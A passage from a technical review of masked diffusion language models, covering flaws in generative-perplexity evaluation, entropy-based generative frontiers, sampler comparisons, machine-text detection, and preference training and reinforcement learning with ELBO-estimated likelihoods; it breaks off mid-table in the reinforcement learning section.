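
Several early papers on masked diffusion reported that, given enough sampling steps, their models reached lower generative perplexity than autoregressive models. Zheng and colleagues traced the advantage to limited numerical precision in the sampling code. With that code, diffusion models overtook the autoregressive baseline at around 2,000 steps, and their generative perplexity fell below 15 near 50,000 steps. But the samples had become repetitive, and in an extreme case consisted largely of the word "lane".

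The code drew tokens with the Gumbel-max trick, which adds a random number to the log-probability of each option and selects the option with the highest total. The random number is −log(−log u), where u is uniform between 0 and 1. In exact arithmetic, this number has no upper limit, and the trick selects every option with the correct probability. In 32-bit arithmetic, u can't exceed 1 − 2⁻²⁴, so the random number can't exceed about 16.6 and the trick almost never selects very unlikely options.

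Using more steps makes this worse. At each step of the original sampler, a position can stay masked, and the probability of revealing any particular token there shrinks as the number of steps grows. If the denoiser gives a token a probability of 1 in 100,000, that token's log-probability in the first of 2,048 steps is −19.1, and the largest 32-bit draw raises it only to −2.5. Staying masked scores higher than −2.5 in all but about five cases in a million. Rare tokens therefore nearly disappear, much as they do when the temperature is lowered to concentrate sampling on likely tokens.

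To confirm the cause, Zheng and colleagues generated eight samples with each of three versions of the code, using 2,048 steps:

| Sampling code | Generative perplexity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 31.24 | 5.17 |
| 64-bit | 126.11 | 5.66 |
| 64-bit with the 32-bit cap added | 28.64 | 5.12 |

Adding the cap to the 64-bit code brought back the low perplexity, so the cap was responsible. In a fuller comparison using 64-bit sampling, the diffusion models had generative perplexities of around 100, while the autoregressive model's was below 40. Zheng and colleagues found no notable fault in 32-bit samplers that decode one token at a time.

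### Comparing models at equal entropy

Papers now commonly report entropy alongside generative perplexity, usually unigram entropy, which is computed from the token frequencies within a sample. This catches repetition such as "lane lane lane", but it often doesn't settle which model is better, because one has lower perplexity and the other has higher entropy.

Small changes in temperature can also reorder models. Pynadath and colleagues compare three small diffusion models, MDLM, Duo and CANDI, using three combinations of temperatures between 0.875 and 1.0, and each combination gives a different ranking. They describe the models' entropies as within about 0.3 of one another. If the divergence stays fixed, lowering the entropy by 0.3 cuts generative perplexity by 26%. The gap is larger in one combination, where MDLM has an entropy of 5.89 at eight steps and Duo has 5.07.

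To fix this, they run each model at a range of temperatures and plot generative perplexity against entropy. The resulting curves, which they call generative frontiers, allow models to be compared at the same entropy. At equal entropy, the model with the lower generative perplexity must also have the lower divergence. They take the relevant range of entropies from real text. In the OpenWebText validation set, the middle half of the entropies lies between 5.37 and 5.55, and one standard deviation either side of the mean covers 5.21 to 5.66. Entropies of 5.89 and 5.07 are outside both ranges, so that ranking should carry little weight.

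The frontiers of Duo and CANDI cross. Duo has the best generative perplexity at the entropy of real text, while CANDI has the highest entropy at a generative perplexity of 17.54. The 17.54 target is a little arbitrary because it is the perplexity of real text under a small autoregressive baseline, not under GPT-2 Large.

*UNIFUSION* (2026) presents a method for converting autoregressive models into diffusion models, and its results show why both generative perplexity and entropy are needed. Both improve when its small model uses 256 sampling steps instead of 16. Generative perplexity falls from 143.9 to 97.8, and entropy rises slightly from 5.246 to 5.263. Some competing models have lower generative perplexities at 256 steps, but their entropies are only 5.01 to 5.16. High entropy doesn't prove quality either. At 16 steps, DiffuGPT-S has an entropy of 5.51, but its generative perplexity is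 494 and its output resembles noise.

The frontier method is weak because it relies on unigram entropy, a poor substitute for the entropy in the formula. Unigram entropy ignores word order and repetition across samples. A model that wrote the same memorised news article every time would look excellent on the frontier, with normal unigram entropy and very low generative perplexity, despite having no diversity at all. Pynadath and colleagues defend the substitute by arguing that unigram entropy is an approximate upper limit on the true entropy per token. But an upper limit doesn't establish which of two models has the higher true entropy, and the model that repeats one article has a true entropy of zero however high the limit is.

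Subtracting unigram entropy from the log of generative perplexity does not give the divergence. For the small *UNIFUSION* model, this would give 4.58 − 5.26 = −0.68, and a divergence is never negative.

The frontier may also fail to show real differences between models. Pynadath and colleagues found that MDLM, Duo and CANDI had nearly the same frontiers after 50,000 training steps as after a million. They recommend the shorter run for testing new methods, but acknowledge that generative perplexity may be too coarse to detect later improvement.

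### Choosing between unmasking rules

Generative perplexity can also help choose a sampler for an existing model. The ELBO cannot compare samplers because it always assumes random unmasking, but DUEL gives each unmasking rule its own likelihood.

Turok and colleagues tested which measures can identify the sampler that produces better text. They used two models. A 110-million-parameter block diffusion model with blocks of 16 tokens generated 1,024-token texts without a prompt, and the 8-billion-parameter LLaDA continued 32-token openings for 256 tokens. They ran each model with three unmasking rules, at one, two, four and eight tokens per step. The rules were to unmask from left to right, to start with the positions where the model was most confident, or to start with those where the two most likely tokens differed most in probability. Comparing each pair of rules at the same speed gives 12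 comparisons per model.

For each comparison, Claude Sonnet 5, a language model from Anthropic, judged about 500 pairs of unlabelled texts, one from each sampler, in both orders. Turok and colleagues counted a comparison as decided if the 95% confidence interval for the win rate excluded 50%. They checked whether three measures ranked the samplers the same way as the judge: DUEL perplexity on held-out text, generative perplexity under GPT-2 Large, and MAUVE. MAUVE represents 1,000 generated and 1,000 human texts as vectors and measures how similar the two collections are, with higher values meaning more similar.

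| Comparisons ranked as the judge did | DUEL | MAUVE | Generative perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 million parameters, decided | 7 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| 8 billion parameters, decided | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| All decided | 14 of 14 | 12 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| All, including undecided | 21 of 24 | 16 of 24 | 15 of 24 |

All six of generative perplexity's failures on decided comparisons involve the small model and have the same cause. When the small model revealed several tokens per step from left to right, its output collapsed into loops. Token entropy was 4.0 to 4.6, against about 4.9 for the other rules, so reporting entropy would have exposed the collapse. The loops gave left to right the best generative perplexity, but the judge ranked it last. One sample repeats the token "I" 264 times and has a perplexity of 4.76 under GPT-2. A sample from the rule that compares the two most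 likely tokens, garbled but recognisably about a flight to Warsaw, has a perplexity of 336.1.

MAUVE's two misses are ties. At eight tokens per step, every sampler for the small model scored 0.005, presumably because all the texts were so far from human writing that MAUVE could no longer distinguish them.

Something other than model size may explain why generative perplexity did so much better with LLaDA. Both experiments used nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold. The threshold was 0.9 for the small model and 0.98 for LLaDA, and Turok and colleagues credit the looser setting with suppressing the loops. The comparison can't separate this effect from those of model size, text length and having an opening to continue. DUEL also leaves nucleus sampling out of its calculation, so it scored a slightly different sampler from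 the one that produced the text the judge model evaluated.

Even without loops, generative perplexity can favour the worse text. Turok and colleagues show two LLaDA continuations of the same opening, each written one token at a time under a different rule. One is fluent prose about volcanoes that ends in gibberish, with a generative perplexity of 9.8. The other is a rambling but coherent personal story, with 34.1. The judge chose the story whichever text came first, mainly for its coherence. Generative perplexity averages over tokens, so the volcano text's smooth first half outweighs its ending. However, this pair was hand-picked, and over all the samples from the two rules, generative perplexity favoured the same rule as the judge, whose preference was too slight to count as decided.

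### How much the judge can settle

Using a language model as ground truth is reasonable here, up to a point, because a judge that reads the whole text can detect a loss of coherence that an average over tokens can miss. Coherence was the main reason for the judge's verdict in 79% of decided comparisons for the small model and 55% for LLaDA. Hiding the samplers' identities and swapping the order also remove two obvious sources of bias. But without human raters, the study doesn't test whether people would make the same choices.

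The texts were also very bad. Turok and colleagues had the judge rate samples individually from 1 to 10, and at two tokens per step the averages for the three rules were between 1.00 and 1.11 for both models. At four and eight tokens per step they were at or near 1. All 14 decided comparisons come from these three settings. At one token per step, where the average ratings were about 2.3 for the small model and 1.7 for LLaDA, none of the six comparisons was decided. Turok and colleagues argue that a direct choice between two texts still works when both are poor, and win rates of up to 92% support this. Still, the experiment mostly shows which rule does worst when the sampler generates too many tokens per step.

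The 14 decided comparisons are not independent tests either. The left-to-right rule lost 12 of them, so anyone who always guessed that it was the worst rule for parallel unmasking would get those 12 right. DUEL's perfect score is good evidence that it detects this weakness, but much weaker evidence that it can choose between two rules that both produce decent text.

### Detecting machine-written text

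Some detectors of machine-written text also use an outside model's perplexity. They flag unusually predictable text, whereas generative perplexity scores predictable text as better. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tested several commercial detectors, GPTZero relies on perplexity and on "burstiness", which is how much perplexity varies across a text. Pangram, another commercial detector, is a trained classifier that doesn't use perplexity. *VietBinoculars* (2025) describes the research method Binoculars as taking the ratio of perplexity to cross-perplexity, which measures how surprising one model's predictions are to a second model. None of these detectors needs a likelihood from the model that wrote the text.

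In its original form, DetectGPT needs a model's log-likelihoods to test whether that model wrote a text. It compares the text's log-likelihood with those of slightly altered versions, because a text the model wrote tends to score clearly higher than its altered versions. For a masked diffusion model, all of these log-likelihoods would have to be estimated, and noise in the estimates could easily hide the difference.

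The best of these methods work well on ordinary language model output. In *ARB* (2026), a detector benchmark, Fast-DetectGPT caught 91.2% of directly generated texts and Binoculars caught 93.5%, with thresholds that wrongly flagged 1% of human texts. There appears to be no published test of such detectors on text from LLaDA, Mercury or Dream, another open masked diffusion model.

The closest substitute is a comparison of text statistics in *Can You Detect the Difference?* (Tarım and Onan, 2025). Tarım and Onan had LLaDA and the autoregressive model LLaMA 7B each rephrase 500 scientific abstracts and write new ones from the titles alone. They then measured the perplexity of all the texts under GPT-2.

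| Mean perplexity under GPT-2 | Human | LLaMA | LLaDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing an abstract | 43.03 | 18.37 | 44.62 |
| Writing one from the title | 43.03 | 25.27 | 17.26 |

Tarım and Onan conclude that diffusion text evades detectors designed for autoregressive models. Their rephrasing results are consistent with this, since a threshold can't separate perplexities of 44.62 and 43.03. But LLaDA also stayed closer to the original wording than LLaMA did, which may be why its perplexity is close to that of the human text.

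LLaDA's new abstracts, by contrast, were more predictable than both LLaMA's and the human ones. If the perplexities were roughly normally distributed, the reported means and standard deviations would imply that a random human abstract has a higher perplexity than a random LLaDA abstract about 92% of the time, and than a random LLaMA abstract about 86% of the time. Tarım and Onan nevertheless call LLaDA's new abstracts doubly stealthy, citing a burstiness of 0.184 as closer to human writing. LLaMA's burstiness of 0.307 was in fact closer to the human value of 0.334. They also calculated burstiness from sentence lengths, whereas GPTZero uses sentence perplexities.

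Both models ran at temperature zero, which always selects the most likely token. Higher temperatures would probably make both models' text less predictable and could change which model's text is easier to detect.

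## Reward models and preference training

Pre-training teaches a language model to continue text, and preference training then pushes it towards answers that people like. The data are usually pairs of answers to the same prompt, labelled to show which is better. Preference methods turn these labels into a reward, which is a score for how good an answer is. Some kinds of reward depend on a likelihood and others don't.

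| Reward | What a language model has to supply | With a masked diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | one number from its output layer | no likelihood needed |
| Judge with a one-token verdict | the probability of "Yes" at one position | exact, in one pass |
| Direct preference optimisation | two sequence likelihoods per answer | ELBO estimates |
| Step-by-step log-ratio | two token distributions per step | exact, but only for one unmasking order |

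### Scalar rewards and one-token verdicts

A scalar reward model is typically a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number. It is trained using the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ is σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards and σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ) is the sigmoid function. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the preference people expressed.

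Reward models score text without using a sequence likelihood, so existing ones can score text from a diffusion model. *Reward-Weighted Sampling* (2025) uses six public reward models to guide LLaDA-8B-Instruct during generation and to evaluate the results. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly uses the Skywork-Reward-v2 models with Dream-7B, but during optimisation its reward model takes response embeddings as input instead of discrete tokens. Policy-gradient training on a scalar reward still needs the generator's likelihoods to compute its updates.

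A short search found no reward model built on a masked diffusion language model. The nearest designs use diffusion for something other than text. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) passes the prompt and answer through a frozen language model, then uses a small diffusion network to turn Gaussian noise into a vector of rewards. Repeated sampling shows how uncertain the reward is, so a cautious user can rank answers by a lower confidence bound instead of the average. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) adds a scoring head to a pretrained image diffusion model. The resulting model takes the noise level as an input and scores noisy images, so it can judge unfinished ones. A text version would have to score partially masked answers.

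A judge with a one-token verdict takes the prompt, the answer and a question such as "Is this answer correct?" as input, and the reward is the probability of "Yes". A masked diffusion model can compute this probability exactly if the verdict is the only masked position. If the judge writes out its reasoning first, the probability is exact only given that reasoning, as with an autoregressive judge. I found no published masked diffusion judge of this kind either.

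### From a reward to a likelihood ratio

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. According to *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), this avoids an unstable reinforcement learning stage that keeps several large models in memory and needs fresh samples for every update.

The derivation starts from a standard objective, which *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Refinement* (2025) writes out for diffusion language models. The aim is to find the distribution p over answers that maximises

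average reward − β · KL(p ‖ p_ref)

The reference model p_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and β controls how strongly the penalty keeps p close to the reference. The best p reweights the reference model's answers by their reward:

p(y | x) = p_ref(y | x) · exp[r(x, y) / β] / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt x, so nobody can compute it. Solving for the reward gives

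r(x, y) = β log [p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers have the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. Writing y₊ for the preferred answer and y₋ for the rejected one, and leaving out the prompt, the difference is

s = β log [p(y₊) / p_ref(y₊)] − β log [p(y₋) / p_ref(y₋)]

and the DPO loss is −log σ(s). The model in training, called the policy, takes the place of the ideal p. Its log-likelihood ratio to the reference model, scaled by β, acts as an implicit reward. Each pair contributes to the gradient with weight σ(−s), so pairs that the policy ranks wrongly have the most influence.

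Each preference pair requires four sequence log-likelihoods, which an autoregressive model can compute in four forward passes. *LLaDA 1.5* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces all four with ELBOs. *LLaDA2.0* (2025) does the same with a block diffusion ELBO, training on 1.5 million preference pairs with β = 0.1.

### Subtracting one lower bound from another

An ELBO equals the log-likelihood minus a gap that is never negative. Subtracting the reference model's ELBO from the policy's gives

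ELBO difference = true log-ratio − (policy's gap − reference's gap)

The term in brackets can be positive or negative, so the ELBO difference is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the log-ratio. The text "AB" shows how much the two can differ. The reference is the earlier model, which gives "AB" probabilities of 0.40 and 0.14 under the two generation orders, averaging to a likelihood of 0.27. The table shows three ways training could change these two probabilities.

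| Policy's two orders | Likelihood | True log-ratio | ELBO difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 and 0.05 | 0.30 | +0.11 | −0.36 |
| 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.08 | +0.05 |
| 0.40 and 0.0014 | 0.20 | −0.30 | −2.30 |

In the first two rows, the implicit reward has the wrong sign. The second row shows how training can raise the ELBO of a preferred answer while lowering its likelihood, by bringing its probabilities under different orders closer together. The third row matters for rejected answers, because making the text nearly impossible under one order lowers the ELBO as much as a tenfold drop in likelihood would, but makes the text only 26% less likely.

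### Noise inside the loss

Even if every ELBO equalled the log-likelihood it bounds, training would still have to estimate it from random masks. These estimates are unbiased, and so is the score s, which only adds and subtracts them. The loss estimate is still biased, because −log σ(s) is nonlinear in s.

Suppose the true score is 1, so the policy ranks the pair correctly, and the estimate is equally likely to be 3 or −1. The true loss is 0.31, but the two estimates give losses of 0.05 and 1.31, which average 0.68. A policy with no preference between the answers would have a loss of 0.69, so the average loss barely reflects what the policy has learned about this pair. The pair's weight in the gradient also rises, from 0.27 to an average of 0.39. Only a less noisy estimate can remove this bias, because the bias is present in the expected loss of every pair, regardless of the number of pairs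 or the length of training.

The loss curve is convex, so noise always raises the expected loss. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) describes how Diffusion-DPO, a method for image models, uses the same inequality to get an upper bound on its loss that is easy to train on. For text, the expected noisy loss is also an upper bound on the loss with exact ELBOs, but not necessarily on the loss with exact likelihoods.

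Zhu and colleagues prove that the size of the bias is at most the standard deviation of the score, averaged over pairs. The extra variance in the loss is at most four times the score's variance. They therefore focus on reducing the score's variance.

### How LLaDA 1.5 reduces the noise

Variance-reduced preference optimisation estimates each ELBO from eight random masks by default, which takes about eight times the computation of a single mask. Each mask has its own randomly drawn masking level. Drawing several masks at the same level would leave more variance for the same amount of computation, because the average would include fewer levels.

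The policy and the reference model also use the same masks for the same answer. Zhu and colleagues call this antithetic sampling, although "common random numbers" is the more common name. Suppose the policy gives every token in "AB" a probability 10% higher than the reference model does, whatever is visible. With shared masks, every draw gives an ELBO difference of exactly 0.19, because the choice of masks shifts both estimates equally. With separate masks, the difference has the same mean but a standard deviation of about 1.2. Real models don't differ by a constant factor like this, but the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so their estimates should be strongly correlated.

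The table shows the main results of the ablation, in which Zhu and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time. GSM8K consists of school arithmetic problems, HumanEval of programming tasks, and Arena-Hard of difficult user requests.

| Levels × masks per level | Shared masks | Variance of score | Variance of gradient | GSM8K | HumanEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | – | – | – | 78.6 | 49.4 | 10.0 |
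| 1 × 1 | yes | 44.0 | 13.0 | 80.1 | 50.6 | 13.5 |
| 1 × 4 | yes | 7.3 | 4.7 | 81.4 | 48.2 | 13.8 |
| 2 × 2 | yes | 4.7 | 2.5 | 82.3 | 48.8 | 13.4 |
| 4 × 1 | yes | 2.2 | 2.5 | 82.8 | 51.2 | 13.9 |
| 8 × 1 | yes | 1.0 | 1.6 | 83.3 | 52.4 | 14.3 |
| 4 × 1 | no | 2,183.7 | 10.6 | 82.0 | 47.0 | 15.6 |

More masks and more levels both help on GSM8K, but the exact variances may be unreliable. Averaging four independent draws should cut the variance from 44.0 to 11.0, yet the measured value is 2.2. The figures come from 128 preference pairs with eight repeats each, so a few extreme draws could explain the discrepancy.

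In the last row, without shared masks, the score's variance is about a thousand times higher, yet GSM8K falls by only 0.8 points and Arena-Hard has its best result. Zhu and colleagues suggest that separate masks may expose the model to more varied data. The form of the gradient probably also explains some of this. The reference model is frozen, so its noise enters the gradient only through the weight σ(−s), which always lies between 0 and 1. When the score's standard deviation is 47, that weight is close to a random choice between 0 and 1. Training then ignores roughly half the pairs and learns from the rest at full strength, which is wasteful but still moves the model in the right direction. The gradient's variance, measured on one layer as a proxy, rises only about fourfold.

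### What LLaDA 1.5 gained

Zhu and colleagues trained LLaDA 8B Instruct for one pass over 350,000 preference pairs, with β = 0.2. This took about 405 hours on H100 graphics processors, which they say is under 0.5% of the compute used for pre-training. Scores rose on all nine main benchmarks. The largest gains were 4.7 points on GSM8K, 4.3 on Arena-Hard and 4.0 on IFEval, which tests instruction following, while the competition mathematics score rose by only 0.4. On MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test outside the main nine, the score fell from 37.0 to 35.7.

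Some of the improvement may come from the data. Zhu and colleagues used a reward model to select good examples, and replaced some preferred answers with ones written by more advanced language models. They didn't report a control that trains on the preferred answers alone. The ablation gives a better idea of what noise reduction adds. Of the 4.7-point gain on GSM8K, 1.5 points come from training with a single mask per ELBO, and going from one mask to eight adds the other 3.2. HumanEval is less informative because it has only 164 problems. The 3.0-point gain there amounts to five problems, and three of the ablation runs scored below the model they started from.

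### Learning from unpaired ratings

Many products collect a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on single answers rather than preferences between pairs of answers. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) can train on these ratings. It takes the log-ratio of an answer's probabilities under the policy and the reference model, subtracts a baseline, multiplies by β and applies the sigmoid. For a good answer, the loss falls as the log-ratio rises relative to the baseline. For a bad answer, the loss falls as the log-ratio drops.

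Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, replace the log-ratio with an ELBO difference and call the result ELBO-KTO. The standard baseline is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, which takes too much computation to estimate here, so they use the mean ELBO difference over the training batch, which requires no extra computation. In three comparisons, this baseline raised the win rate by 5.3 to 9.3 percentage points over using no baseline.

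A badly wrong score of −40 gives a DPO loss of 40, whereas the KTO loss has a fixed maximum, so one noisy estimate can't dominate the batch. But KTO's sigmoid is nearly flat at both ends, so an answer with an extreme estimate contributes almost nothing to the gradient. Centring the scores on the batch mean keeps more of them on the steep part of the curve. Jindal and colleagues also share masks between the two models and spread them over masking levels, following Zhu and colleagues.

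LLaDA-8B-Instruct was trained separately on two public datasets, with eight masks per answer for kto-mix-14k and four for UltraFeedback-Binary. GPT-4o mini then compared each trained model's answers to held-out prompts with the original model's, in both orders, with ties split equally.

| Win rate against LLaDA-8B-Instruct (%) | kto-mix-14k | UltraFeedback-Binary |
|---|---|---|
| ELBO-KTO | 65.9 | 62.3 |
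| LLaDA 1.5 | 57.2 | 60.3 |
| Good answers from the dataset | 70.1 | 61.6 |
| Bad answers from the dataset | 47.3 | 40.0 |

With GPT-4.1 mini as a second judge, ELBO-KTO scored 63.8% and 62.2%. The model trained on UltraFeedback-Binary stayed close to the original on other benchmarks. Its GSM8K score rose from 79.5 to 82.8, and its score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell from 78.0 to 77.3. Removing good answers from the training data hurt much more than removing bad ones.

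Jindal and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with LLaDA 1.5 isn't like for like. ELBO-KTO was trained on data from the same source as the test prompts, and LLaDA 1.5 on a different collection. UltraFeedback-Binary originally contained pairs of answers, which Jindal and colleagues split into separate good and bad examples. Training DPO on the original pairs with the same budget would have shown how much information the split loses, but they don't report doing this.

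### Step-by-step rewards from two models

A process reward model scores each step of an answer while the model is still writing it. This is awkward for diffusion models, whose intermediate states are texts full of holes, and labels for such states hardly exist. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RFG*, use the log-ratio of two existing models instead, a method they call reward-free guidance. They define the reward on the whole path from blanks to text:

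reward of a path = β log [p(path) / p_ref(path)]

The probability of a path is a product over its steps, so the reward is a sum of one log-ratio per step. Each term can be computed directly from the two denoisers, without an ELBO or random masks. Chen and colleagues prove that the running total at any step equals β times the logarithm of the average of exp(final reward / β) over completions drawn from the reference model, so it also accounts for the steps still to come. This holds because the ratio p / p_ref for the remaining steps averages exactly 1 over draws from the reference model.

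During generation, both models see the same partly masked text, and the sampler combines their predictions:

log p(guided) = (1 + w) · log p − w · log p_ref + constant

If the enhanced model gives two candidate tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the reference model gives them 0.4 and 0.6, a guidance strength of w = 1 raises the first token's probability to 0.77. Guidance requires a second denoiser pass at every step.

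Chen and colleagues tested this on LLaDA, Dream and further-trained versions of both, always using the corresponding base model as the reference. The table shows accuracy without and with guidance.

| Enhanced model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B Instruct | 79.8 → 81.3 | 38.4 → 39.6 | 45.1 → 47.6 | 49.8 → 50.6 |
| Dream 7B Instruct | 80.9 → 82.1 | 43.6 → 46.4 | 62.2 → 65.2 | 64.6 → 70.4 |
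| d1-LLaDA | 82.5 → 84.7 | 38.8 → 41.6 | – | – |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 81.6 → 82.1 | 42.4 → 44.4 | – | – |
| DiffuCoder | – | – | 69.5 → 78.7 | 72.8 → 74.3 |

Every score rises, by between 0.5 and 9.2 points. As a control for the extra computation, Chen and colleagues also averaged the two models' predictions, which did worse than guidance in every case. However, averaging is the same formula with w = −½, and the unguided model is w = 0, so picking the best w for each benchmark would always match or beat both. They find good results over a wide range of w, but they don't describe choosing w on separate data.

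The two largest gains, DiffuCoder on HumanEval and Dream on MBPP, are the only cases where averaging beat the enhanced model. Chen and colleagues suggest that training had pushed these models too far and that a w between −1 and 0 corrects for this. A negative w moves the sampler against the supposed reward, so these gains are poor evidence that the log-ratio measures quality. The other gains are at most 3.0 points.

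For LLaDA 1.5, the ratio isn't quite the implicit reward from its DPO training either, because DPO used LLaDA Instruct as the reference model, while guidance uses the base model. The ratio therefore also includes what the model learned from instruction tuning. Without guidance, LLaDA 1.5 scores 1.8 points higher than LLaDA 8B Instruct on GSM8K under Chen and colleagues' settings. The gap was 4.7 points in the original evaluation, which tuned the answer length and block size for each model and benchmark.

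A reward for a path also differs from a reward for a text. Suppose the policy generates "AB" from left to right with probability 0.55 and from right to left with probability 0.05, while the reference model's probabilities are 0.40 and 0.14. With β = 1, the reward for the same text is +0.32 if the sampler works from left to right and −1.03 if it works from right to left. The step ratios also leave out the choice of positions. This omission is harmless under random unmasking, where both models choose positions in the same way, but the LLaDA experiments use confidence to choose them.

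### Is the ELBO tight enough?

The average of +0.32 and −1.03 is −0.36, the ELBO difference from the first row of the earlier table. In general, an ELBO difference is exactly the mean log-ratio over random unmasking orders, so one could defend the ELBO version of DPO as training on the average reward of a path. But the DPO derivation applies to the probability of the text, and people judge finished texts without knowing the order in which a model wrote them.

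Zhu and colleagues give a different defence of using the ELBO in place of the log-likelihood. They argue that its bias is negligible for a well-trained model in continuous time, citing diffusion papers from 2015 to 2020, and that the symmetric form of the loss reduces any remaining error. They don't measure the gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood on text. Continuous time doesn't close this gap for masked models, because a model can still assign the same text different probabilities under different unmasking orders.

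Existing measurements suggest a sizeable gap between the ELBO and the exact log-likelihood. Ivanov and colleagues' two perplexities for blocks of four, 21.36 from the ELBO and 18.46 exactly, differ by 0.146 nats per token, or about 44 nats for a 300-token answer. The gap does no harm at the start of DPO, because the policy and the reference model are identical and their gaps cancel. If training then changed the policy's gap on one answer by 5%, the score would shift by about 0.44 at β = 0.2. That shift is smaller than the sampling noise in LLaDA 1.5, where the score has a standard deviation of about 1 even with eight masks, but extra masks don't reduce the shift.

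Because the DPO loss compares two answers, changes in the gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood cancel only if they are the same for both. But DPO pushes the two ELBOs in opposite directions, and a model can raise one by making the likelihoods it assigns under different generation orders agree, and lower the other by making them disagree. It is unknown whether this happens much in real training. The policy stays fairly close to its starting point, which should limit the damage. The benchmark gains show that the method is useful, but not that the bound is tight, because a biased reward can still improve a model.

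A small experiment could settle much of this. With blocks of four tokens, the exact likelihood takes only 15 denoiser evaluations per block, so one could train two copies of a model on the same preference pairs, one with exact likelihoods and one with ELBOs. The share of held-out pairs on which the exact and ELBO log-ratios rank the two answers differently would measure the error directly, and judges could compare the text the two copies write. One could also compute multi-sample ELBOs for LLaDA 8B Instruct and LLaDA 1.5 on the same answers and check whether the implicit rewards change as the number of sampled orders grows. A large change would show that the ordinary ELBO is too loose, but a small one would prove little for long answers, because the sampled orders can miss the few that contribute most to the likelihood.

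## Reinforcement learning with estimated likelihoods

DPO learns from answers collected and labelled before training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers during training, a program or a reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This suits mathematics and coding, where a program can check the result. Scoring an answer doesn't require a likelihood, but updating the model does, and the usual algorithms use one in three places.

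### Where the likelihood enters

The policy gradient comes from an identity:

gradient of the average reward = average over sampled answers of A(y) · ∇ log p(y)

Here ∇ log p(y) is the change in the network's parameters that makes answer y more likely, and the advantage A(y) is the answer's reward minus the expected reward. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a second network to predict the expected reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the usual choice for diffusion models, instead samples several answers to each prompt from the policy and uses their mean reward. If two of four answers are correct, and correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, then A is +0.5 for the correct answers and −0.5 for the wrong ones.

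Writing answers takes most of the compute, so the algorithm reuses each batch for several updates (eight in the experiments of Ou and colleagues). After the first update, the answers come from an older policy, p_old. The ratio ρ = p(y) / p_old(y) corrects for this, and both algorithms maximise

min [ρ · A, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) · A]

where clip moves any value outside the range to the nearest limit. A good answer stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio passes 1.2, and a bad one stops once its ratio falls below 0.8. The limits vary, but 0.2 either side of 1 is typical. The third use is a penalty for drifting from a frozen reference model, which the algorithm estimates from the log-ratio between the two models.

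An autoregressive model can compute the exact likelihood ratio for every token in one pass. A diffusion model has to estimate the log-ratio, and exponentiating that estimate magnifies any error.

### How errors affect the ratio and the penalty

An error of 0.5 in a log-ratio multiplies the ratio by 1.65, or by 0.61 if the error is negative. Clipping the ratio at 0.8 and 1.2 limits the log-ratio to between −0.22 and +0.18, so an error of this size can by itself determine whether an answer contributes to the update. If an overestimate raises a good answer's ratio to 1.65, the answer drops out of the update, but a bad answer with the same ratio stays in with 1.65 times its proper weight, because the minimum in the formula puts no upper limit on the ratio when A is negative.

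Even if errors in the log-ratio average zero, they bias the ratio upward. If they are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the ratio is 65% too high on average. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Stable Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models*, prove bounds on the bias and variance of the GRPO loss that shrink as the variance of the estimated ELBO difference falls.

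Ou and colleagues found the raw ratio for a whole answer unusable, so they divide the log-ratio by the answer's length before exponentiating. For a 256-token answer, an error of 0.5 in the log-ratio then shrinks to 0.002 and changes the ratio by just 0.2%. However, the normalised ratio is no longer the factor by which the answer's probability has changed. A normalised ratio of 1.2 over 256 tokens means the probability has grown by a factor of about 2 × 10²⁰, so clipping limits the average change per token but hardly limits the change in the whole answer's probability.

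The drift penalty has a similar problem. Let d be the reference model's log-likelihood for an answer minus the policy's. Three common estimators of the Kullback–Leibler divergence are −d (called k1), d²/2 (k2) and eᵈ − 1 − d (k3). If d is 10, k2 gives 50 and k3 gives about 22,000. Ou and colleagues tried all three on Sudoku with ELBOs in place of likelihoods. Training with k3 stagnated at a low reward, training with k1 fluctuated wildly before collapsing to zero reward, and training with k2 improved steadily. The failure of k1 isn't surprising, because even with exact likelihoods its gradient averages to zero over the policy's own answers, so it adds noise without keeping the policy close to the reference model.

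### One pass over a fully masked answer

The 2025 d1 method masks the whole answer and random parts of the prompt, runs the denoiser once, and uses the resulting token probabilities in GRPO. Each token's probability therefore depends only on the prompt, although the sampler drew almost all of the tokens with part of the answer already visible.

The text "AB" shows what this misses. Suppose an update raises the probability of B given A from 0.8 to 0.9 and changes nothing else.

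| Quantity for "AB" | New value divided by old |
|---|---|
| One pass, answer fully masked | 1.00 |
| Exponentiated ELBO | 1.06 |
| Likelihood under random unmasking | 1.09 |
| Path from left to right | 1.13 |
| Path from right to left | 1.00 |

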